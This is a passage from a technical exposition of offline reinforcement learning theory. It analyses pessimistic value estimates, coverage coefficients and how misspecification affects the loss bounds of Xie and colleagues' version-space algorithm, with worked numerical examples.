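J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [ J(π) − Ĵ(π) ] + [ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ]

The bracket for π̂ is the learned-policy term that made the earlier bounds depend on uniform coverage. Replacing Ĵ with L turns it into L(π̂) − J(π̂), which is never positive, so the bound still holds without it, however poorly the data cover π̂.

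The lower estimates have to be valid for every policy, since the algorithm might return any policy, but they have to be close to the true value only for the comparator. Validity doesn't require coverage. If the data never reach the states that a policy visits, zero is still a valid lower estimate because rewards are never negative. Making all the estimates valid at once usually adds a term like log |Π| to the statistical error, which is modest even for very large policy classes.

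Validity is also the assumption that misspecification can violate. If L(π̂) can exceed J(π̂) by an amount e, the bound on the loss rises by e. More data may not remove this excess when it comes from a wrong function class. The excess is an error in the estimated value of the learned policy, whichever comparator we choose.

### Penalties in tables

The simplest way to get a valid lower estimate is to subtract a penalty from each estimated value. In a one-step problem with rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues use

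L(a) = r̂(a) − √( log(2|A|/δ) / (2 N(a)) )

where r̂(a) is the average reward of action a in the data, N(a) is the number of records of a, and |A| is the number of actions. The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers is likely to be from its mean. It makes all the lower estimates valid together with probability at least 1 − δ. An action with no records gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.

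In the earlier two-action dataset, with 990 records of a1 and 10 of a2, the penalties at δ = 0.05 are 0.047 for a1 and 0.468 for a2. If the average rewards are 0.5 and 0.8, the lower estimates are 0.453 and 0.332, so the algorithm takes a1 even though a2 has the higher average. With a million records in the same proportions, the penalty for a2 falls to 0.015, and the algorithm takes a2 if the averages are unchanged.

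The loss relative to any action a is at most twice a's penalty, because r̂(a) may be too low by one penalty and the algorithm subtracts another. If a has coefficient C and there are n ≥ 8C log(1/δ) records, at least n/(2C) of them are very probably for a. Substituting n/(2C) into the penalty bounds the loss by 2 √(C log(2|A|/δ)/n).

Without the penalty, good coverage of the optimal action does not guarantee a small loss, even in the tabular setting. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that for every sample size of at least 500, there are problems where the optimal action makes up at least 1/1.1 (about 91%) of the data distribution, but choosing the action with the highest average reward gives an expected loss of almost 0.3. A poor action with only one or two records can have a perfect average by luck, and if there are many such actions, one of them probably will.

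Pessimism does not always make the best use of good data. If the optimal action accounts for more than half of the data distribution, the loss from choosing the most common action shrinks exponentially with n. With a large enough penalty, the penalised rule also chooses the most common action, but then it no longer achieves the √(C/n) rate when the optimal action is rarer. No single setting of the penalty is optimal in both cases. This conflict disappears in one-step problems with at least two states, where the penalised rule achieves the best possible rate for every C, up to logarithmic factors.

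For tabular problems with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues combine the penalty with value iteration. With S states and a coefficient C clearly above 1, the loss is of order √(SC/((1 − γ)⁵n)), ignoring logarithms. Their lower bound for any algorithm has (1 − γ)³ instead of (1 − γ)⁵, so the two rates differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). All of these errors go to zero as n grows, because a table can represent any value function.

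### Penalties in linear models

In problems too large for a table, the algorithm needs a penalty that takes account of what records of one state reveal about another. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed such a method, pessimistic value iteration, for problems that last H steps without discounting. It works backwards from the last step. At step h, it does the following:

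1. It estimates the expected reward plus the next step's value, T V̂_{h+1}, by regression.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a) from the estimate at every state-action pair, and clips the result to the range of possible values. This gives Q̂_h.
3. It chooses the action with the highest Q̂_h in each state, and uses that highest value as V̂_h.

The analysis requires a penalty at least as large as the regression error at every pair and every step, with high probability. Let ι_h = T V̂_{h+1} − Q̂_h be the amount by which the penalised estimate falls short of its target. Under this condition, ι_h lies between 0 and 2Γ_h. The loss relative to the optimal policy π* then satisfies

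J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Σ_h E_{π*}[ι_h] − Σ_h E_{π̂}[ι_h] ≤ 2 Σ_h E_{π*}[Γ_h]

where E_π averages over the pairs that π visits at step h. The sum for π̂ has a minus sign in front of it and contains only non-negative terms, so we can drop it.

Jin and colleagues call the π̂ term "spurious correlation" because the policy and the estimation errors come from the same data. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and rewards carry normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. One action has thousands of records and the other has one. Each action's average reward is an unbiased estimate, but the higher of the two averages is about 0.4 in expectation, because the learner picks the rare action only when its single reward exceeds the other action's average. The π* term has no such selection bias because the optimal policy doesn't depend on the data.

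To construct a penalty, Jin and colleagues assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the expected reward and all transition probabilities are linear in a known vector φ(s, a) of d features. The penalty is

Γ_h(s, a) = β √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a) )

where Λ_h is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the step-h records, and β is of order dH up to logarithms. With one indicator feature for each pair, this becomes β/√(N(s, a) + 1), which is again a penalty based on counts. With two features and a thousand records that all have φ = (1, 0), the penalty is 0.03β for any pair with those features, even one that the data never contain. For a pair with φ = (0, 1), it is β.

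If the data cover the feature directions that the optimal policy visits, the loss after K trajectories is of order d^(3/2) H²/√K, up to logarithms. The behaviour policy may change during data collection, as long as rewards and next states follow the true process. Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the general linear result up to factors of d and H, so uncertainty about the optimal policy limits what any method can learn from the data.

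### Why penalties need more than completeness

Xie and colleagues point out that pointwise penalties usually require more than Bellman completeness when the function class F is general. Completeness concerns only functions in F, but in its backward recursion, pessimistic value iteration applies the Bellman operator to the penalised function f − Γ, which may not be in F. The next regression can then be misspecified even though F is complete.

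The earlier class containing only the zero function is complete when all rewards are zero. If the algorithm subtracts a constant penalty of 0.1, then with γ = 0.9 the discounted target for the next regression is −0.09, which is outside the class. Clipping at zero would fix this example because the true values are zero, but it would not help where the values are positive and the penalty changes their shape.

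Tables avoid the problem because they contain every function. A linear Markov decision process avoids it for another reason. If P(s' | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ m(s') and the expected reward is φ(s, a)ᵀ θ, then for any function V of the next state,

(T V)(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ [ θ + Σ_{s'} m(s') V(s') ]

The Bellman backup of V is linear in φ however irregular V is, so it remains linear when V is computed with a penalty subtracted. This property is much stronger than completeness, which concerns only functions V in the class.

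The penalty must also be valid at every state-action pair, while least squares controls error only on average under μ. For linear functions, the matrix Λ_h bounds the error even at pairs missing from the data. General function classes lack the linear structure that makes this possible. The general theorem of Jin and colleagues applies to any class once a valid penalty is supplied, but it does not provide one. Xie and colleagues call it highly nontrivial to obtain such an uncertainty measure for general functions.

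### Pessimism over a version space

Xie and colleagues avoid penalties by working with whole functions. For each policy, they keep every function that is roughly consistent with the data and the Bellman equation, and take the lowest value that any of these functions gives the policy at the initial state. They call this Bellman-consistent pessimism.

The loss resembles the one in the minimax algorithm, except that it uses the evaluation operator T^π, so the next action comes from π instead of a maximum. Let ℓ_π(g; f) be the average over the dataset of

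( g(s, a) − r − γ f(s', π) )²

The estimated squared Bellman error of f for policy π is

B_π(f) = ℓ_π(f; f) − min over g in F of ℓ_π(g; f)

The inner minimum again removes the random variation of the next state. With unlimited data, B_π(f) falls short of the true squared error only by the squared L2(μ) distance from T^π f to F. The version space of π contains the functions with a small estimated error:

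F_π = all f in F with B_π(f) ≤ τ

The algorithm then returns

π̂ = the policy in Π that maximises the minimum, over f in F_π, of J_f(π)

where J_f(π) is the value that f gives π at the start. Here the lower estimate L(π) is the inner minimum. The algorithm applies T^π only to functions in F, never to a penalised function, which is why completeness is enough.

The threshold τ must be large enough for each F_π to contain a good approximation of Q^π. Let ε_real be the realizability error, which the theorem measures under the occupancies of all policies in Π. After conversion from the paper's squared error, the threshold is

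τ = 139 V_max² log(|F||Π|/δ)/n + 39 ε_real²

The part that depends on n allows for statistical error and shrinks as the dataset grows. The other part remains, and setting it requires a value for ε_real, which is usually unknown.

The earlier example in which least squares chose the wrong action shows why the version space must not be too small. The true values there are 0.5 for a1 and 0 for a2, while f gives 0.5 and 0.6, and g gives 0.4 and 0. With unlimited data, the squared errors are 0.0036 and 0.0099, so B_π is 0 for f and 0.0063 for g. (The policy makes no difference to these numbers in a one-step problem.)

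If τ is at least 0.0063, the version space contains both functions. The lower estimate is then 0.4 for a1 and 0 for a2, so the algorithm takes a1 and loses nothing. If τ is smaller, only f remains, the lower estimate for a2 is 0.6, and the algorithm loses 0.5, just as least squares did. The formula gives τ = 0.39 because ε_real, the largest error of g, is 0.1. This τ is far larger than necessary, but it keeps both functions in the version space.

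Taking the minimum once, over whole functions, can also be less pessimistic than taking it separately at each state. Suppose a policy starts in state x or state y with equal probability, and two functions fit the data. One assigns 0.4 to x and 0.6 to y, and the other reverses these values. The lowest value at each state is 0.4, so the pointwise pessimistic estimate of the policy's value is 0.4. The policy's value is 0.5 under both functions, so the minimum over the version space is 0.5.

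When there are few actions, Xie and colleagues obtain an error bound for linear models that satisfy realizability and completeness. It is smaller by a factor of √d than the bound for pessimistic value iteration, so the same guarantee needs d times fewer records. (The proof in the conference version mishandled greedy policies. The corrected version uses softmax policies, which choose actions at random and favour those with higher scores.) Jin and colleagues mention that splitting the sample can improve the factor of d in their own penalty, so the difference may partly reflect the proofs rather than the kind of pessimism.

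### The theorem

Let ε_comp be the completeness error, which is the largest L2(μ) distance from T^π f to F over all f in F and π in Π. Combine the two errors into

ε = √( ε_real² + ε_comp² )

Let f_max and f_min be the functions in F_π that give the comparator π its highest and lowest values at the start, and let Δ = f_max − f_min. Theorem 3.1 of Xie and colleagues holds for every comparator π in Π and every number C ≥ 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss J(π) − J(π̂) is at most the sum of an on-support term of order

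√C [ V_max √( log(|F||Π|/δ)/n ) + ε ] / (1 − γ)

and an off-support term

min over ν of Σ max(d^π − ν, 0) · [ Δ − γ P^π Δ ] / (1 − γ)

The sum runs over state-action pairs, and P^π averages a function over the next pair when π chooses the next action. The minimum is over distributions ν whose Bellman transfer coefficient for π is at most C, so the Bellman error under ν is at most √C times the error under the data distribution.

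We can think of ν as the part of the comparator's behaviour that the data cover. If ν can equal d^π, the off-support term is zero. Otherwise, the term adds up the disagreement between f_max and f_min over the visits that ν misses. This disagreement is the difference between the two functions' Bellman errors, which equals Δ − γ P^π Δ because the reward cancels. This difference can be zero even at pairs that the data never contain, if the functions in the version space extrapolate in the same way.

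When the comparator chooses a2 in 5% of cases and a2 makes up 1% of the data, setting ν equal to the comparator's occupancy requires C = 5 and covers all of the comparator's choices. Setting ν = μ requires only C = 1 but leaves 4% of those choices uncovered, all at a2. If e is the error before the coverage factor, and the functions in the version space differ by at most 1 at a2, the bounds are 2.24e for full cover and e + 0.04 for partial cover, ignoring constants. Partial cover gives the smaller bound when e = 0.1 (0.14 compared with 0.22), but full cover does when e = 0.01 (0.02 compared with 0.05).

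Running the algorithm does not require finding the best split, because C and ν appear only in the proof and the bound holds for every choice of them simultaneously. Xie and colleagues contrast this with a pessimistic algorithm by Liu and colleagues (2020), which ignores estimates from pairs that are rare in the data. That algorithm needs an estimate of the data distribution and a cutoff, chosen in advance, for what counts as rare.

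### The proof in three steps

The proof adds approximation errors to the argument about lower estimates. For each policy π, it treats F_π as an interval of possible values, from the lowest J_f(π) to the highest.

**Step 1: the intervals nearly contain the true values.** The threshold ensures that every F_π contains the best approximation to Q^π. Telescoping its Bellman errors shows that this function gives π a value within ε_real/(1 − γ) of J(π). The lower end of the learned policy's interval is therefore at most J(π̂) + ε_real/(1 − γ), and the upper end of the comparator's interval is at least J(π) − ε_real/(1 − γ). It follows that

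J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ max_{f in F_π} J_f(π) − min_{f in F_π̂} J_f(π̂) + 2 ε_real/(1 − γ)

**Step 2: the comparator replaces the learned policy.** Since π̂ has the highest lower end of any policy in Π,

min_{f in F_π̂} J_f(π̂) ≥ min_{f in F_π} J_f(π)

Substituting this into the inequality from step 1 leaves

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J_{f_max}(π) − J_{f_min}(π) + 2 ε_real/(1 − γ)

Apart from the ε_real term, the bound is now the width of the comparator's interval. The width of the learned policy's version space no longer affects the bound, however large it is.

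**Step 3: the data limit the width.** Telescoping the Bellman errors of both functions under π gives

J_{f_max}(π) − J_{f_min}(π) = { E_{d^π}[ f_max − T^π f_max ] − E_{d^π}[ f_min − T^π f_min ] } / (1 − γ)

Both expectations are under the comparator's occupancy. Both functions are also in F_π, so their Bellman errors under μ are small. With unlimited data, these errors are at most

e = √( τ + ε_comp² )

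in L2(μ), directly from the definitions of B_π and ε_comp. If the transfer coefficient from μ to d^π is C, the width is at most 2 √C e/(1 − γ). With finite data, e gains a statistical term of order V_max √(log(|F||Π|/δ)/n), and the published proof also adds a further ε_comp. If the data cover the comparator only partly, splitting d^π into a covered part and a remainder produces the off-support term.

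Coverage enters only in step 3, after the algorithm's choice of π̂ has replaced the learned policy with the comparator. Step 1 still involves the learned policy, because the best approximation to Q^π̂ must have a small Bellman error under d^π̂. That step needs no coverage coefficient only because the definition of ε_real already includes d^π̂.

### Competing with the optimal policy and the behaviour policy

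Two corollaries follow by choosing the comparator. If Π contains the optimal policy π*, and the transfer coefficient from μ to its occupancy is at most C, the off-support term is zero. Corollary 2 then gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ O( √C [ V_max √( log(|F||Π|/δ)/n ) + ε ] / (1 − γ) )

The transfer coefficient is never larger than the density ratio, so a finite C_{π*} is enough. The bound has the same form as the one for the minimax algorithm, including a single factor of 1/(1 − γ), but C now concerns one policy instead of every greedy policy of the function class.

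Corollary 3 takes the comparator to be the behaviour policy π_b, the policy that collected the data. If μ is the occupancy of π_b and Π contains π_b, the coefficient is 1, and

J(π_b) − J(π̂) ≤ O( [ V_max √( log(|F||Π|/δ)/n ) + ε ] / (1 − γ) )

The learned policy may be somewhat worse than the policy that collected the data, because the ε term does not vanish, but it cannot be much worse, however narrow that policy's behaviour was. The coefficient also stays small when a few policies contribute to the dataset. If μ is an equal mixture of the occupancies of four clinicians' policies, each occupancy is at most 4μ, so the coefficient for the best clinician is at most 4 and the error grows by at most a factor of 2. The algorithm does not require information about which clinician was best or which clinician produced each record.

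With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can have a value above 10. Leaving out constants, the misspecification term is √C ε/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.01, it takes these values:

| Coverage coefficient C | √C | Misspecification term |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 1.01 | 1.005 | 0.10 |

These are the coefficients of the two actions in the earlier dataset. If the data cover the comparator as well as they cover a1, but cover some other policies as poorly as they cover a2, a bound that uses uniform concentrability has a misspecification term of about 1.0 for every comparator. The pessimistic bound has a term of about 0.10 for this comparator.

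If log(|F||Π|/δ) is 30, statistical error in this example stays larger than misspecification error until the dataset has about 30 million records, again ignoring constants. This number is the same for both values of C because the coverage factor multiplies both terms.

If the whole ε of 0.01 is realizability error, the constants in the published proof raise the two figures to about 25 and 2.7. The first is above 10 and so rules out no possible loss, but the second still rules out some. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the loss depends on coverage than for certifying a particular policy.

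The tenfold difference in the table also holds ε fixed, but ε_real is defined to include errors under the occupancy of every policy in Π. We therefore can't conclude from the table alone that only the comparator's coverage matters for approximation error.

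## Does pessimism charge only the comparator's coverage for approximation error?

The answer depends on how we measure approximation error. If ε is an L2(μ) error, the loss of a version-space algorithm can depend on how well the data cover the policy it returns. The comparator's coverage is enough if ε also bounds the error under policies that the data cover badly, and Xie and colleagues define ε_real to include this requirement. The difference is easiest to see in a one-step problem, where the regression target is the reward for every policy.

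### The learned policy's overestimate

Let r(a) be the true reward of action a, between 0 and 1, and let F be a class of reward functions that may not contain r. Assume unlimited data, so that only approximation error matters. Let f be the function in F with the smallest L2(μ) error, and call that error ε = RMS_μ(f − r). Write f(π) for the average of f over the actions that π takes.

As before, L(π) is the lowest value that any function in the version space gives π, and the algorithm returns the policy π̂ with the highest L. Since the version space contains f, L(π̂) is at most f(π̂), but f(π̂) may now be too high. For any comparator π,

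J(π̂) = f(π̂) − E_π̂[ f − r ] ≥ L(π̂) − E_π̂[ f − r ] ≥ L(π) − E_π̂[ f − r ]

Subtracting from J(π) gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [ J(π) − L(π) ] + E_π̂[ f − r ]

The bracket concerns only the comparator. If every function in the version space has an L2(μ) error of at most e, the change of measure bounds the bracket by √C_π · e. The remaining term is the average amount by which f overestimates the learned policy's actions. The earlier argument didn't include this term because every lower estimate was valid when the class was correct.

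The change of measure bounds f's average overestimate of r under the learned policy π̂ by √C_π̂ ε. Because π̂ is not known in advance, a guarantee stated beforehand has to use √C_all ε. If f is within ε_∞ of r at every action, the overestimate is also at most ε_∞, however poor the coverage. Underestimating r at the learned policy's actions does not increase this term, because errors enter it with their sign.

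### A class with one function

In the earlier dataset, a1 makes up 99% of the records and a2 makes up 1%, and their true rewards are 0.5 and 0. Suppose F contains a single function f, which assigns them values of 0.5 and 1. It matches the true reward for a1 and overestimates the reward for a2 by 1, so its L2(μ) error is √(0.01 × 1²) = 0.1.

The version space contains only f, whatever the threshold, so the lower estimates are 0.5 for a1 and 1 for a2. The algorithm takes a2 and loses 0.5. This loss violates a comparator-only bound of 2ε√C_π, which would be about 0.20 because the coefficient of a1 is 1.01. In the inequality above, the comparator's bracket is zero and the overestimate is 1, which equals ε times the full factor of √100.

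The comparator-only bound fails for any constant c, because the loss exceeds cε√C_π when a2's share of the data is small enough. If a2 makes up one record in a million, for example, ε falls to 0.001 and 2ε√C_π to about 0.002, but the loss is still 0.5.

In the same example, the behaviour policy takes a1 in 99% of cases, earns 0.495 and has a coefficient of exactly 1, while the learned policy earns nothing. The earlier guarantee that the learned policy cannot be much worse than the behaviour policy therefore fails if we replace ε_real with an L2(μ) error.

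With only two actions, one could average the rewards for each and would not need a function class. In a realistic problem, a2 would represent many actions, each too rare to estimate separately. The function class would tie their values to those of common actions, and it could do this badly with little effect on the average error.

The result changes if the class also contains the function g from the earlier examples, with values 0.4 and 0. Any threshold of at least 0.0001 then keeps both functions in the version space, so the lower estimates become 0.4 and 0. The algorithm takes a1, and its loss falls from 0.5 to 0. The smallest L2(μ) error in the class barely changes, because g's error is 0.0995, so it hardly distinguishes the two classes. The smallest sup-norm error does distinguish them, because it falls from 1 to 0.1.

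### What a sup-norm assumption buys

Suppose some function h in F is within ε_∞ of r at every action. If the threshold is τ = ε_∞², the version space contains h, because the squared L2(μ) error of h exceeds the smallest in the class by at most ε_∞². Every function in the version space has a squared L2(μ) error of at most 2ε_∞². Using h in place of f in the inequality above gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ ( √(2C_π) + 1 ) ε_∞

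The bound for pessimism contains only the comparator's coefficient, and least squares has no such guarantee. In the earlier class with f = (0.5, 0.6) and g = (0.4, 0), the smallest sup-norm error is 0.1, so the bound on pessimism's loss relative to a1 is about 0.24, while least squares loses 0.5.

The comparator's coefficient still multiplies ε_∞ in this bound, although Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) avoid such amplification in regression by changing the regression method. The main difficulty is the assumption that the error is small at every action. A flexible class can fit the data well and still be far from the truth at actions that the data rarely contain, and a dataset can't be used to confirm that the error is small at an action it doesn't include.

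A weaker assumption is enough if the learner restricts its policies. Suppose Π contains only policies that take each action at most K times as often as the data do. Then C_all is at most K, and the overestimate is at most √K ε. In the one-function example with K = 4, the algorithm takes a2 as often as allowed, in 4% of cases, and loses 0.02 relative to a1. But the restriction excludes any comparator with a coefficient above K, so the learner must decide in advance how far from the data a good policy might lie. In problems with many steps, the ratios of action probabilities multiply along a trajectory, so a limit of K at each step does not keep the occupancy ratio below K.

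The regularised objective that Zhao and colleagues study imposes a softer limit of this kind. It subtracts 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy departs from a reference policy, here the behaviour policy. For an estimated reward f, the best policy under this objective multiplies each of the behaviour policy's probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(η f). If f lies between 0 and 1, no probability can grow by more than a factor of e^η. In the one-function example, this policy takes a2 about 1.6% of the time when η = 1 but more than 99% of the time when η = 20, so weak regularisation gives little protection against the overestimate.

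Zhao and colleagues also use a pessimistic penalty, and their guarantee depends only on the coverage of the optimal policy. They assume that the class contains the true reward function, so the guarantee has no approximation term. Their penalty at an action is a confidence radius multiplied by a measure of how much two functions in the class can differ there, relative to their average difference on the data. If the class contains only one function, the penalty is zero. In a larger class, the radius shrinks as the dataset grows, but an overestimate from misspecification does not. A penalty designed for statistical error therefore doesn't remove the learned-policy term when the class is misspecified.

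### A penalty for poor coverage

If the learner knows μ and an upper bound on ε, it can subtract a penalty for misspecification as well. Let f be the least-squares fit, and define

L(π) = f(π) − ε √C_π

The change of measure shows that f(π) differs from J(π) by at most ε√C_π for every policy, so L(π) never exceeds J(π). The original argument for pessimism then applies without any additional term. If π̂ maximises L,

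J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π) = [ J(π) − f(π) ] + ε √C_π ≤ 2 ε √C_π

This is the comparator-only bound that the version-space algorithm violated. Each policy's penalty grows with its own concentrability coefficient, so policies whose values could be greatly overestimated receive large penalties.

| Policy | f(π) | √C_π | Penalty ε√C_π | L(π) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a1 | 0.5 | 1.005 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
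| Always a2 | 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 in 1% of cases | 0.505 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.495 |

Of the two deterministic policies, a1 scores much higher. If the learner may also choose randomised policies, the policy in the last row, which copies the data exactly, scores highest. It is only 0.005 worse than a1, well within the bound of 0.20.

In a one-step problem with many states, the data and the policy share the same distribution of states, so C_π depends only on the ratio of action probabilities. The learner then needs to know the behaviour policy but not the distribution of states. Knowing the behaviour policy is realistic when the dataset comes from software that recorded the probability of each action, and much less so when it comes from human decisions.

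The learner can replace ε with any upper bound ε̄ ≥ ε, and the guarantee becomes (ε + ε̄)√C_π. If ε̄ is less than ε, the penalty no longer covers the whole overestimate, and the bound gains a term (ε − ε̄)√C_π̂ that again depends on the learned policy. In the example, the algorithm switches from a2 to a1 once ε̄ exceeds about 0.056.

Data can provide an upper bound on an L2(μ) error. With many records, the average squared difference between f and the observed rewards approaches ε² plus the variance of the reward noise. This limit is at least ε², and equals ε² if rewards are noiseless. If the reward for a1 is instead 1 or 0 with equal probability, the root-mean-square difference is about 0.51. A penalty that uses this value still favours a1, but the guaranteed bound on the loss relative to a1 becomes about 0.61, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 0.5.

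The penalty is harder to use in a problem with many steps. Telescoping the Bellman errors shows that subtracting √C_π e/(1 − γ) from J_f(π) still gives a valid lower estimate, where e is the L2(μ) Bellman error of f for policy π. But knowing μ is no longer enough to compute C_π, which also requires the occupancy d^π and therefore depends on unknown transition probabilities.

### Two norms in the multi-step theorem

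The theorem by Xie and colleagues avoids the counterexample through its definition of realizability error. They call a distribution admissible if it is the occupancy of some policy in Π. After conversion to unsquared errors, their assumption is that for every policy π in Π, some function f in F satisfies

RMS_ν( f − T^π f ) ≤ ε_real for every admissible ν

The same f has to work for all the admissible distributions, but Xie and colleagues need to consider only the data distribution for the completeness condition.

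The one-step example shows why the distribution used to measure realizability error matters. With only one step, T^π f = r for every f and every policy, so the completeness error is 0.1. Since Π includes the policy that always takes a2, ε_real is 1, and the theorem's bound relative to a1 is larger than the actual loss of 0.5. If the theorem had also used the L2(μ) error of 0.1 for realizability, the example would contradict it once a2 was rare enough, whatever its constants.

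Suppose we know only that for each policy, some function in F has an L2(μ) Bellman error of at most ε_μ. The change of measure then gives

ε_real ≤ √C_all ε_μ

Xie and colleagues also observe that their realizability assumption holds if the L2(μ) error is small and the density ratio is bounded for every admissible distribution. Bounding the ratio for every such distribution is the classical condition for a dataset with good coverage of all policies. Deriving the assumption this way therefore brings back the uniform coefficient that the theorem appeared to avoid.

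Substituting this bound into their guarantee turns the realizability part of the misspecification term into something of order

√(C_π C_all) ε_μ / (1 − γ)

With C_π = 1.01, C_all = 100, ε_μ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is about 1.0 before constants. The earlier comparison gave 0.10 for the same comparator because it held ε_real fixed at 0.01. If 0.01 is instead an L2(μ) error, the tenfold advantage over the uniform bound disappears.

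The product of the two coefficients is worse than necessary. It arises because the theorem uses ε_real to set the version-space threshold as well as to bound the learned policy's overestimate. The threshold only needs to admit a function with a small Bellman error on the data. With unlimited data we can set τ = ε_μ², and every function in the comparator's version space then has an L2(μ) Bellman error of at most √(ε_μ² + ε_comp²). For the learned policy, the version space contains a function whose L2(μ) Bellman error is at most ε_μ. Telescoping both errors gives

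J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ { √C_π √( ε_μ² + ε_comp² ) + √C_π̂ ε_μ } / (1 − γ)

The completeness error appears only with the comparator's coefficient. It allows functions with large Bellman errors to remain in the version space, which can make the comparator's lower estimate too low. The learned policy's lower estimate can also be too low, but that cannot make the algorithm overrate the policy. The realizability error appears with both coefficients, since the learned policy's version space may contain no function close to the policy's true value.

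The comparator's coverage is enough when F contains Q^π for every policy in Π but is not Bellman complete. In that case, ε_real is zero and the multiplier of ε_comp involves only C_π. The earlier zero-reward example with the constants 0 and 1 has this kind of misspecification.

These coefficients can also be Bellman transfer coefficients, because both steps apply the change of measure only to functions in F. The learned-policy term can then be much smaller than it would be with the density ratio. This makes no difference in the example with one function, because the only Bellman error lies entirely on a2 and has a transfer coefficient of 100.

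The two kinds of realizability error also differ in what a learner can discover about them. The average squared residual of a function bounds its L2(μ) Bellman error from above, even when transitions are random. The error under the worst admissible occupancy, however, depends on state-action pairs that the dataset may not contain. Model selection, which Xie and colleagues suggest as a possible way to deal with the unknown ε_real in their threshold, cannot detect errors at missing pairs if it uses the same data.

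### Discarding rare state-action pairs

A learner with access to μ but not to the occupancies can still avoid relying on estimates where data are scarce. Xie and colleagues describe the earlier algorithm by Liu and colleagues (2020) as doing this in multi-step problems by truncating Bellman backups from rare state-action pairs, which does not require the occupancy of any policy.

The effect on approximation error is easy to work out for a one-step version of the filter. Keep f(a) if μ(a) is at least a cutoff b, and replace it with zero otherwise. Zero is never an overestimate here, so only the kept actions can contribute one. At those actions, no policy's density ratio exceeds 1/b, and the learned policy's overestimate is at most ε/√b. If q is the probability that the comparator takes a discarded action,

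J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ ( √C_π + 1/√b ) ε + q

The bound now depends on a cutoff b that the learner chooses, instead of the uniform coefficient. In the example with one function, any cutoff above 0.01 and up to 0.99 discards a2 and keeps a1, so the algorithm loses nothing. A cutoff of 0.01 or less keeps a2, and the algorithm loses 0.5. The bound relative to a1 is about 0.24 with b = 0.5 and about 0.55 with b = 0.05.

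This filter is cruder than the density-ratio penalty because it applies to each action separately. If a thousand actions are equally common in the data, any cutoff b above 0.001 discards all of them. A cutoff that keeps them gives a factor 1/√b of at least 31.6, even when the comparator is the behaviour policy, with C_π = 1. For that comparator, the density-ratio penalty has a total multiplier of 2.

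Xie and colleagues object that the approach of Liu and colleagues requires a density estimate. Estimating the density of state-action pairs is difficult in high dimensions and adds its own errors to the bound. They also write that such estimation is not provably possible in the standard linear Markov decision process.

Liu and colleagues' guarantee also applies only to comparators with a bounded density ratio, so it excludes linear problems in which the data cover the comparator's feature directions but not all of its state-action pairs.

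In return, a density-based method depends less on an untestable assumption about f. The version-space algorithm uses the function class to extrapolate from the data, which helps if the class extrapolates correctly and hurts if it doesn't. A filter removes both the helpful and the harmful extrapolation.

### Greedy and pessimistic choices in reward learning

Lee and colleagues give explicit bounds for both a greedy and a pessimistic policy when the reward class is misspecified. Their setting is the earlier reward-learning problem, in which the misfit depends only on the context. For a deterministic policy π, they define

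C(π) = the average over contexts of 1/π_b(π(x) | x)

where π_b is the behaviour policy and π(x) is the action that π takes in context x. This averages over contexts instead of taking the worst one. If π's action has a behaviour probability of 0.5 in half the contexts and 0.01 in the other half, C(π) is 51, compared with a largest density ratio of 100. Their uniform coefficient, which we can write C_F, takes the largest value of 1/π_b in each context over all actions that some function in F ranks highest, and then averages over contexts.

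Before measuring the error, Lee and colleagues subtract from each function its average under the behaviour policy in each context. This centring leaves the differences between actions unchanged, and those differences are all that matter for choosing an action. Let Δ be the error of the centred estimate. Since Δ averages to zero under π_b in every context, its value at an action a is

Δ(x, a) = E[ ( 1{a' = a}/π_b(a | x) − 1 ) Δ(x, a') ]

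where a' comes from π_b and 1{a' = a} is 1 when the two actions match and 0 otherwise. The factor in round brackets has a mean square of 1/π_b(a | x) − 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality therefore bounds a policy's average error by √(C(π) − 1) times the root-mean-square size of Δ. If the behaviour policy always takes the same action as π, C(π) is 1 and the bound is zero, because an error shared by all observed actions disappears on centring.

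Let κ be an upper bound on the root-mean-square size of Δ. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each context, and its loss relative to the optimal policy π* is at most

2 κ √(C_F − 1)

The pessimistic policy maximises the average estimate minus κ√(C(π) − 1), and its loss is at most

2 κ √(C(π*) − 1)

For direct regression on the rewards with unlimited data, the paper's regression theorem gives κ = √2 ε in unsquared terms. The approximation parts of the two bounds are therefore 2√2 ε √(C_F − 1) and 2√2 ε √(C(π*) − 1).

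A small example satisfies all their assumptions. The true rewards are still 0.5 for a1 and 0 for a2, and the class contains the functions (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.6). The function (0, −0.5) is the true reward minus a constant, so it ranks the actions correctly, but direct regression selects (0.5, 0.6) because its L2(μ) error is only 0.06. The greedy policy then takes a2 and loses 0.5, while the greedy bound is about 1.7. With κ = √2 × 0.06, the pessimistic scores are about 0.49 for a1 and −0.24 for a2, so the pessimistic policy takes a1, and its bound is about 0.017.

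Lee and colleagues note that the learner can easily approximate this penalty's average over contexts by sampling, but must know the behaviour policy to compute the coefficients and an upper bound on ε to compute κ. They mention a worst-case bound on ε based on the ranges of the rewards and the functions, but warn that it can be far too large when the misspecification is small.

Regression on reward differences removes the approximation term in this setting, so with unlimited data neither policy has any loss when its coefficient is finite. In the small example, this regression selects (0, −0.5), and even the greedy policy takes a1. Lee and colleagues also prove that acting greedily after direct regression can have a constant loss in a problem where difference regression finds an optimal policy with probability approaching one.

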